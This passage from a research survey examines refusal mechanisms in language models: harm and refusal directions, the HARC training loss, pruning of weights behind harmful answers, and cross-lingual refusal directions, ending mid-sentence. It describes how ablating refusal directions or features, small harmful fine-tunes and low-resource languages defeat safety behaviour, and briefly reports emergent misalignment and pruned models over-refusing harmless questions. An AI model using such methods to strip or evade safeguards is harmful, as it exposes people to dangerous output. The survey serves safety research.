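*ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early but changes what the model writes there. The model assesses the request and then writes a decision, which controls the rest of the response. Training has its largest effect around this decision rather than on the opening words of a refusal.

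In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, an agreeable opening is a poor guide to what they will do. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the final layers of such a model strongly favor words like "Okay" at the start of its reasoning, whether the eventual output is harmful or not. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that on harmful requests, the intention to refuse, as measured by a probe, dropped sharply in the last few tokens of reasoning before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to attention heads that suppress refusal.

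### Does repairing the link confirm the diagnosis?

If models comply because harm and refusal have come apart, then training the two signals to rise together should help. HARC does this with an extra loss during fine-tuning. For a harmful request, the loss is:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last request token and the harm direction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. The target m is 0.5. If a harmful request has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises p_ref. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive value of p_harm or p_ref. HARC applies the same losses during the response, trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and penalizes changes to its answers to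 harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of jailbreak. Their attack success figure is a judge's harmfulness rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Refusal of harmless requests (XSTest) | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Refusal of harmless requests (CoCoNot) | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
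| Average capability score | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

Attack success fell about 4.7-fold in both models, with almost no change in capability. It also fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B. Refusals of harmless requests increased more in the larger Qwen model, rising from 0.027 to 0.148 on CoCoNot.

Much of this improvement doesn't depend on the coupling loss. The researchers removed parts of the method and retested Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four jailbreaks:

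| Training | Attack success | Refusal of harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.109 |
| Refusal training only | 0.180 | 0.239 |
| Refusal training, with a penalty for changes on harmless requests | 0.233 | 0.065 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 0.035 |

Plain refusal training achieved more than four-fifths of the full method's reduction in attack success, but it more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. The last two rows isolate the effect of the coupling loss, which roughly halved both the remaining attack success and the refusals of harmless requests. Applying the loss only before the response or only during the response gave about the same attack success as applying it at both points, so these results don't show that it is needed at both.

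This is reasonable evidence that the harm and refusal directions are useful targets for training, but weaker evidence that their separation caused the original failures. Despite its name, the coupling loss has no term that makes refusal depend on harm. It raises both readings on harmful requests, so it might work just by strengthening refusal. Applying the same loss to the refusal direction alone, or to unrelated directions in the same layers, would help distinguish these explanations. Fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples also undid the repair, roughly the same number as it took to undo plain refusal training.

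HARC helped least against code-like requests, which fits the diagnosis. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced their attack success only from 0.350 to 0.290, compared with a drop from 0.470 to 0.060 for semantic rewriting. Code-like requests had produced little harm signal, so HARC had little to connect to refusal.

Chua and colleagues add that the loss gives almost no training signal on inputs nearly perpendicular to both directions. But the formula implies the opposite, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that HARC learned from ordinary harmful requests, and this did not transfer to code-like ones. The researchers suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions, which would test whether the limit comes from the training data or from the model's ability to recognize the harm.

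## Do different kinds of harm share one refusal mechanism?

Safety training can't cover every kind of harm or every way of asking. A company may train a model to refuse help with weapons, fraud and harassment, and users may then ask about a harm that wasn't in the training data. If refusals of different harms share one mechanism, the model already has most of what it needs to refuse these new requests, but if each harm has its own mechanism, the model may have none for the new harm.

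Researchers have given three main answers. The work of Arditi and colleagues suggests that one direction controls all refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues take a position in between, in which all refusals share a core of features, supplemented by many specialized ones.

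### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request, mainly in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other five cover requests the model can't carry out, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for refusal or other non-compliance and on 32 harmless prompts, measured just before the response.

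The refusal directions for crime and hate speech were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.917. Those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.127, and typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. When grouped by similarity, the directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

The middling values are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. Two categories could therefore get the typical value without having anything special in common. The crime and hate speech pair is well above this baseline, but both sets of prompts come from the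 same benchmark, so a shared writing style could be part of the reason.

Most of the variety in these directions also comes from differences other than the type of harm. Asking for a missing detail is quite different from declining to help with a crime, so a low cosine between those two directions is little evidence about whether crime and hate speech share a mechanism. The cosines between directions for different harms suggest that they do.

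### Why steering along any direction causes refusal

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The model had previously refused half of each kind and answered the rest. At the strongest settings they report, steering along the crime direction made both Gemma and Llama refuse every prompt. Steering along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities made Gemma refuse 99% of harmful requests and 96% of harmless ones, and Llama 92% and 90%. One non-safety direction had a weaker effect on Llama, which refused 65% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones. In general, though, steering more strongly along any direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

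Directions can differ a lot and still do this if they overlap on the part that later layers use to decide. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first entry of an activation is large, and take these two directions:

r_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)  and  r_2 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The two directions have a cosine of only 0.36, but steering along either one with α = 10 adds 6 to the first entry, so both cause the same number of refusals. The other two entries could affect the wording, with one producing a warning about the law and the other an apology for not being able to process audio. Joad and colleagues found similar differences in style, from policy-based refusals to requests for clarification.

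The similarity at the strongest settings is partly a ceiling effect, since two directions that both make a model refuse nearly everything can't differ much in their effects. But the sparse autoencoder results also suggest that the categories share parts of a refusal mechanism. The team took the ten features most associated with refusal in each category, averaged their directions and steered with the result, which again raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

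They then listed the top 1,000 features for each category in Gemma. At layer 9, 591 features appeared in all 11 lists. The lists drew on only about 1,400 distinct features, but random lists of 1,000 from that pool would have had only about 34 features in common. Using the same harmless prompts for most categories probably also raised the overlap. The number of shared features fell to 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31, which fits the idea that refusals become more specialized in layers closer to the output.

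Removing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. Ablating a direction computed from safety refusals made Gemma's refusals of crime and hate speech requests collapse, but about 30–50% of refusals in the non-safety categories remained. Ablating a direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly in every model tested. This makes it more likely that the refusals that remained after ablation in Llama were due to a poorly chosen direction rather than a backup mechanism.

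### Changing how a model refuses

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured how a harm direction affects the wording of refusals. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions, such as what its system prompt contains, which Gemma-2-9B also declines to answer. Adding the harm direction while the model handled these questions raised the rate of safety-related terms from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but it now talked about illegal and harmful activities.

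Their ablations were more selective than steering. Removing 250 features aligned with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Removing 250 features aligned with questions about the model itself cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The second ablation had less effect than the drop to 35% suggests, because the model mostly switched from formal refusals to deflections and disclosed little more than before.

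Khindkar and Povarova considered whether the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits or separate detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. They favor separate circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. Removing the harm features did almost nothing at layer 9 but had a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, while the self-reference features had their largest effect at layer 9.

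The evidence for this is weak. Each test used 10 to 20 prompts, and at layer 20 the effect of the self-reference features on compliance could have been zero. At layer 31, removing the harm features also weakened refusals of self-referential questions, as expected if both kinds of refusal pass through a shared late stage.

### Cones of directions and dormant features

Wollschläger and colleagues complicate the single-direction account in a different way. They describe *concept cones*, sets of directions made by mixing several basic ones:

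r = λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ at least 0

Any direction in such a cone can control refusal, and they found cones with up to five dimensions. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result, since their search needed only one direction that worked, and a cone contains infinitely many. Having several dimensions also doesn't imply a separate mechanism for each harm, because the b's are defined as directions that control refusal, and nothing in that definition ties b_1 to weapons or b_2 to fraud.

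They also showed that perpendicular refusal directions, like the harm directions that Park and colleagues studied, need not be independent, so we can't determine the number of separate mechanisms by counting directions.

A model may also have refusal features that do nothing until others fail. In *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of features whose removal would stop Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from refusing. They found 110 features in Llama across 861 harmful prompts, and removing the relevant ones produced harmful answers to 70% of the prompts. In Gemma they found 2,538, and removal worked on 33%.

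Many of these features were inactive on the prompts where they supposedly mattered. When the researchers removed only the active ones, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Apparently, removing some features causes inactive ones to switch on and keep the refusal going, which Prakash and colleagues compare to a hydra growing new heads.

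Some of these dormant features may not be backup safety mechanisms. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at the fixed system tokens, and nearly all of those at the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the user's request, so a feature that switches on there can't be detecting harm in the request, though it could help stabilize the model in general after an ablation.

The study also tried to match Llama's features to five kinds of harm. Most features were active on dangerous or sensitive topics, often along with at least one other kind of harm, which suggests that the model reuses features across harms. But human annotators, who judged features from their descriptions and the text that activated them most strongly, agreed with the assigned categories only 13.4% of the time. Many of the descriptions were about programming syntax or punctuation. The overlap is therefore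 weak evidence for a shared concept of harm.

### Producing harmful content is a separate mechanism

Refusing a request and writing a harmful answer are different abilities, and different kinds of harm could share a mechanism for writing the answer even if they didn't share one for refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for individual weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that help a model write harmful answers once something has bypassed its refusals.

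They started with harmful answers that each model had written with its refusals disabled. For each answer, the loss L is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to it. Every weight W then gets a score:

I(W) = W × (∂L/∂W)

Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). If the score is negative, removing the weight makes the harmful answer less likely, so the weight helps produce it. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

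The method removed only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which for Llama is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion. The models' answers became much less harmful under several ways of bypassing refusal, while most general abilities survived. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The method did not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, because removing weights for answering trivia questions also damaged the models' harmful answers.

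To test whether harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using one category of harm and tested the model on another, after removing prompts that belonged to both. Weights chosen from malware requests, for example, also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Almost every pair of categories showed this transfer. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not at all with those for trivia.

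Pruned models could still recognize harm, with some loss of accuracy:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

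The researchers supplied the opening of each response for these measurements because the pruned models otherwise often refused to discuss whether a request was harmful. Llama's false alarms are a drawback, and pruning also raised its refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%, so some of the removed weights had probably been suppressing refusals.

Refusal also seems to depend on fewer layers than the harmful generation it prevents. Removing refusal-related weights from just five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them from every layer. For the weights behind harmful answers, no range covering a quarter of the layers was enough to match full removal, and half the layers were enough only in Llama.

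Safety training appears to make that ability easier to isolate. OLMo-3-7B has public checkpoints from successive stages of training, so Orgad and colleagues could measure how far pruning reduced harmfulness at each stage while costing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia:

| Training stage | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
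| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After fine-tuning on example responses, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more, since the benefit shrank to 38.5% with refusal disabled. After preference training, pruning impaired the model's ability to write harmful content. The checkpoints don't show that preference training caused this change, because later checkpoints also had more training overall. But with refusal disabled, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, reached only 39.7%, compared with 97.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

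In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues found that, as with harmful compliance, some of the weights behind this effect work across topics, and removing those identified from one topic, such as risky financial advice, often reduced it for others. Removing the harmful-answer weights helped much less consistently, so a model can share weights across topics for one kind of misbehavior and use mostly different weights for another.

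In these experiments, researchers removed weights identified using malware requests, and the model also became worse at writing hate speech. This doesn't establish that training a model to refuse malware requests will make it refuse to write hate speech.

### Some refusals are easier to lose

If refusal were one switch with the same connection to every harm, weakening it should affect all harms about equally. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, weakened refusal in 24 open-weight models and found large differences. Their edit targeted cybersecurity, but refusals about misinformation fell the most:

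| Kind of harm | Average change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | −22.3 |
| Cybercrime | −15.5 |
| Harassment | −14.0 |
| Chemical and biological | −13.3 |
| Illegal activities | −12.3 |
| Copyright | −8.2 |

Refusals fell on average in all six domains, which suggests that the domains share something. The differences in how much they fell in each domain are harder to interpret. If a model already answered many of the requests in a domain, its refusals there had less room to fall. Kimi K2, one of the larger models, refused only half of the copyright requests before the edit. Results also varied widely between models, and some barely changed while others lost refusals in every domain. Hadetskyi and colleagues speculate that some refusals are easier to remove than others.

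### How a shared control can miss a new harm

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because most of them concern different parts of the process. A simplified model makes this easier to see. Suppose a model adds up signals for different kinds of harm and refuses when the total passes a threshold T:

w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + w_3 h_3 + … > T

Each h measures how strongly the model detects one kind of harm, and each w is how much that signal counts toward refusal. The weighted sum is the shared control. Steering adds to this sum directly, so almost any refusal direction will push it over the threshold, whatever the request is about. Ablating features that feed one of the h's can remove one kind of refusal and leave the others in place. If misinformation requests usually pass the threshold by a small margin, weakening refusal in general will affect them first.

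A model can fail to refuse a new kind of harm for two reasons. It may have no signal that responds to the harm, so every h stays low. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across categories than refusal directions do, so a model that recognizes one harm may not recognize another. Or the model may detect the harm, but the signal may have little effect on refusal. This would fit the results of *Unpredictable Safety*, where models that had identified a harm still helped with surveillance far more often than with trafficking.

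Models also differ in what contributes to refusal. OLMo responds mainly to harm, while Llama responds to moral content more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson found only correlational evidence that GPT-OSS-20B resembles OLMo, and the results for a fourth model were unclear. One model might therefore refuse a request that is morally wrong but not obviously harmful while another complies, even if a single direction controls refusal in each.

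Successful steering on a new kind of harm is poor evidence that safety will transfer to it, because steering adds a signal that the model might not produce on its own. A better test would leave one kind of harm out of safety training, then measure harm and refusal separately on requests of that kind. The studies here used chat models that had already finished safety training, and most of the harms they tested are ones developers routinely train models to refuse.

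## Is the refusal direction shared across languages?

Developers mostly use English data to train models to refuse, yet many models also refuse harmful requests in German or Thai. A refusal direction shared across languages would explain this, because English training would then strengthen the same direction that the model uses to refuse in other languages. Researchers can test this by computing a refusal direction from prompts in one language, then removing or adding it while the model responds to requests in another.

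### Swapping directions between languages

Wang and colleagues ran this test with PolyRefuse, their machine-translated dataset, which has 572 harmful test prompts in each of 14 languages. The harmful prompts come from three existing collections of requests that models should refuse, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers translated each response into English and used WildGuard, a moderation model, to classify it as refusal or compliance.

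Before any intervention, compliance with harmful requests varied widely:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues limit their main claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which the model reliably refuses, but they apply the term loosely. They treat German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen complied with 13.5% to 21.0% of harmful requests in those languages. In practice, the term mostly separates Yoruba from the other 13 languages.

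For each language, the researchers found a refusal direction using much the same procedure as Arditi and colleagues. Removing the English direction made models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families comply far more often in every safety-aligned language. Gemma's compliance rose even in Yoruba, from 57% to 87%. The researchers also tested directions from German, Chinese and Thai on the three models in the table. Removing any of these directions eliminated nearly all refusals in the other safety-aligned languages and raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba to more than 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though it did better in Gemma, which refuses more Yoruba requests than the other two models do.

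General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals. In Llama, removing the English direction cut refusals from 99% to 2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing two other difference-in-means vectors, from different layers and tokens, lowered accuracy more and left refusals at 100% and 55%. Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for the English direction in Llama, so their results don't rule out damage to the model's weaker languages.

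A model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful content. When asked in Korean for a campaign to shame overweight people, Gemma without its refusal direction accepted the task but wrote one with a positive message. The researchers say such cases were a fairly small share of the total.

Adding a direction had the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues added the English, German or Thai direction, compliance with harmful requests fell to near zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

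They also computed a vector that separates refusal from harm better, by comparing harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. In six languages, adding this vector to prompts the model had refused made it comply with 20% to 100% of them. Subtracting it from prompts the model had answered reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less. This suggests that the main results don't depend on comparing harmful with harmless prompts. But the researchers don't report whether such a vector from one language works in another, so these results don't show whether languages share it.

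### The ceiling problem

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse where all three models mostly complied with harmful requests, so its results might reflect something peculiar to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the dataset and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

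These high starting points make the effect of removal hard to interpret. The model complied with 92.0% of Tajik requests both before and after Ivanova removed the Tajik direction. The final rate alone looks like a success comparable to those in German or Chinese. Even a perfect intervention could have raised the rate by only 8 percentage points.

Ivanova therefore calculates what share of the possible increase each removal achieved:

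normalized effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Using the English direction on Belarusian requests raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99 in Ivanova's rounded figures. The normalized effect is (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76, or about 0.99. The Tajik direction has a normalized effect of 0 on Tajik requests.

The table below gives compliance after each removal, with the normalized effect in brackets:

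| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

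The English direction transferred to all three new languages. Removing it cut refusals from about 69 to 13 in Bashkir and from about 46 to 5 in Tajik, assuming the test sets again had 572 prompts. The model rarely refuses in these languages, but when it does, it seems to depend on the same direction as in English. The Belarusian direction also transferred well, except to Bashkir.

The normalized effect corrects for the ceiling but amplifies noise near it. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point, or about six responses, shifts the normalized effect by 0.125. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for Tajik compliance without the Belarusian direction runs from 94.9% to 97.9%. That range would put the normalized effect between 0.36 and 0.74, before allowing for uncertainty in the starting rate.

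The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed even on their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction increased refusals of Bashkir requests from about 12% to 28%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, because removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a normalized effect of 0.63. The ceiling can't explain that result, because compliance in Belarusian had room to rise.

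### Why a language might fail to reveal the direction it uses

Removing the English direction works on Bashkir requests, but removing the Bashkir direction doesn't. These results are compatible because the Bashkir direction is only an estimate from Bashkir prompts. If the model hardly ever refuses those prompts, their average activation contains little of whatever produces refusal, and the subtraction picks up other differences such as topic and wording.

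Wang and colleagues filtered out harmful prompts with negative refusal scores, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because it can leave very few prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) lists 260 harmful training prompts per language in its own extension of PolyRefuse. If Tajik prompts passed the filter about as often as the model refuses them, only around 21 of the 260 would remain. The real number could be quite different, because the filter uses only the first token, while the refusal rate is based on WildGuard's classification of the whole response. Choosing the best candidate is also harder in such a language, because the procedure relies on a drop in refusals that were already rare.

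A poor estimate could still work in some languages. Suppose the model refuses when an activation extends more than 5 units along the shared direction, and harmful requests average 8 in English, 6 in Belarusian and 2 in Tajik. If an activation extends s units along the shared direction and nowhere else, removing an estimate with cosine c to that direction leaves:

s × (1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, three-quarters of the original amount is left. The average English request drops from 8 to 6 and the model still refuses, but the average Belarusian request drops from 6 to 4.5 and the model complies. This would fit the Tajik direction's larger effect on Belarusian than on English. Computing an English direction from about 20 prompts, or from prompts that the model mostly didn't refuse, would directly test whether it fails in the same way.

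### How similar are the directions?

If languages share a direction, estimates from different languages should point roughly the same way. Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the difference-in-means vectors from other languages, at every layer and template token. They found consistently high cosine similarity around the layers where they had extracted the directions, near layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma.

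PolyRefuse uses translations of the same prompts in every language, which weakens this comparison. If the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in topic or style, the translations will share that difference, which could make the directions look more alike. This is less of a problem for the removal experiments, because they test whether removing a direction changes what the model does.

Similarity to the English refusal direction seems to be much lower in some other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using machine translations that native speakers had corrected. At layer 16, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language had cosines between −0.15 and 0.14. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46, which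 is a substantial overlap because random vectors with thousands of entries usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages. But they ran no interventions, and Ivanova's results show that a low cosine isn't enough to establish this. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01, yet removing the English direction eliminated about 80% of Bashkir refusals.

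Similarity may also depend on the layer. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25, while the comparison above used layer 30. Oppong and colleagues' main results come from layer 16 in every model, so they might have missed similarity at other layers. The procedure removes a direction from all layers, so overlap at other layers could also explain how the Tajik direction affected Belarusian requests despite being nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30.

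A refusal direction extracted from one language probably combines a part shared across languages with features specific to that language. Aziz and colleagues tried to reduce the language-specific part by pooling activations from ten high-resource languages (those common in web text). In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one did, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two had similar effects. At the best layers, refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. These results would be expected if averaging across languages gave a cleaner estimate of the shared part.

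Models may share only one of the several directions that can control refusal in English. *Minionese* started from an English direction that contrasts refused with answered requests, then fitted four more directions perpendicular to it. For each one, the researchers measured a margin, which is how much further harmful prompts extend along the direction than harmless ones do:

| Model | First direction, English | First direction, other languages |
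|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

In other languages, the four additional directions had margins near or below zero. *Minionese* concludes that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional". The low margins are partly a result of the method, which required the additional directions to be perpendicular to the first, so they could not reuse what it had already captured. But the fitting procedure rewarded margins in other languages and still found no second direction that worked well. The study measured these margins on stored activations and didn't test whether the additional directions affect refusals in any language.

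### Why removing a direction works more widely than adding it

Removing the refusal direction sets the activation along it to zero, so the researcher doesn't need to know how strongly each language activates it. In the example with a threshold of 5, English requests at 8 and Belarusian requests at 6 both drop to 0, and the model complies with both. Removal has little effect on refusals in Tajik, where most requests already fall below the threshold.

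The result of adding a fixed amount, by contrast, depends on where each request starts. Adding 3 moves the average Belarusian request from 6 to 9, well into the range for refusal. It moves the average Tajik request from 2 to 5, right at the threshold, so the model would refuse only about half of Tajik requests if they are spread evenly around that average.

The actual results look much like this:

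| Model and language | Compliance before | Compliance with English direction added | Share of compliance eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Tajik | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba | 58% | 28% | 52% |

For languages where the model rarely refuses, adding the English direction is more informative than removing it. Adding it changed about 280 of the Tajik responses, while removing it changed about 40. So later layers can turn the English direction into refusals in Tajik, even though Tajik requests seldom activate it enough on their own. However, these tests used only harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues showed that adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless ones.

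Aziz and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the starting point matters. Harmful requests in low-resource languages, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, extended less far along the pooled direction than those in high-resource languages. When they added the direction to Qwen2.5-7B at increasing strengths, the lower-resource groups needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rates.

Some requests still got answers after the researchers added the direction, so a weak starting point doesn't explain every failure. The model may also be less able to produce a refusal in a language it writes poorly. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) raised activations to a minimum level along an English refusal direction and reported large increases in refusals. But a manual check found that in the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most of the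 responses counted as refusals were statements of uncertainty about the language. In Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, 92% of the flagged responses in Yoruba were genuine refusals.

Pushing harder can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. The same method made Llama-3-8B refuse between 96% and 100% of them, depending on the language. The 70B model refused nearly all harmful prompts, but Faruna didn't measure how often it refused harmless ones, so it could have been refusing most of those too.

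### Single features may not carry over

A difference in means combines many features, and the combination could transfer between languages even if individual features don't. Faruna also steered Llama-3-8B with one sparse autoencoder feature, selected because it was active on harmful English prompts and inactive on harmless ones:

| Language | Refusals before | Refusals with the feature |
|---|---|---|
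| Igbo | 30% | 100% |
| Igala | 16% | 78% |
| Hausa | 22% | 75% |
| Yoruba | 14% | 20% |
| Arabic | 90% | 42% |

This feature halved refusals in Arabic, which suggests that it does not mean "refuse" in every language. Faruna suggests that Arabic safety representations lie in a different region of the activation space. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the English refusal direction transfers to several languages, including Arabic.

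The Arabic result may have more to do with measurement. Faruna reports that Qwen2.5-7B refuses 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 84% for the same model. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the scoring. Some of Faruna's figures are also inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B in Arabic, Faruna lists a starting rate of 90% and a gain of 21 percentage points from the ordinary English direction, which would put the rate above 100%.

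Sets of features seem to transfer more reliably. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers trained on features from English text also detected toxic text in Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, with a moderate loss of accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because detecting toxic text is a different task from refusing a request.

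### What the shared direction does and doesn't guarantee

Translation quality limits all the PolyRefuse results, especially in the languages with the weakest translations. Wang and colleagues translated the test prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals in meaning. Dutch scored 91 and Yoruba 72, so some apparent compliance in Yoruba may be a response to a garbled or less harmful request. Ivanova checked the new translations using non-native knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

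There is good evidence that models use a common direction to refuse in the better-supported languages, because removing a direction estimated from any one of several languages stops refusals in the others. For Bashkir and Tajik, the same conclusion is based on about 115 refusals in one model, though results from adding the direction also support it. Researchers can recover this direction only from languages in which the model refuses often enough to provide a usable estimate.

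Requests in different languages can also share a refusal direction without activating it equally. PolyRefuse tests what happens when the direction is removed or artificially added. An ordinary request in Yoruba involves neither intervention, so whether the model refuses depends on how strongly the request itself activates the direction.

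## Why is refusal weaker in some languages if the direction is shared?

Harmful requests in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba activate the shared direction less strongly than the same requests in English. The model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English, or it may recognize the harm but refuse less reliably.

### How far apart are harmful and harmless requests?

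Wang and colleagues argue that refusal is weaker in some languages because the model is worse at recognizing harmful requests in them. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages. Harmful requests that the model answered fell between the two clusters.

They measured the separation with the *silhouette score*. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group (harmful or harmless) and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is:

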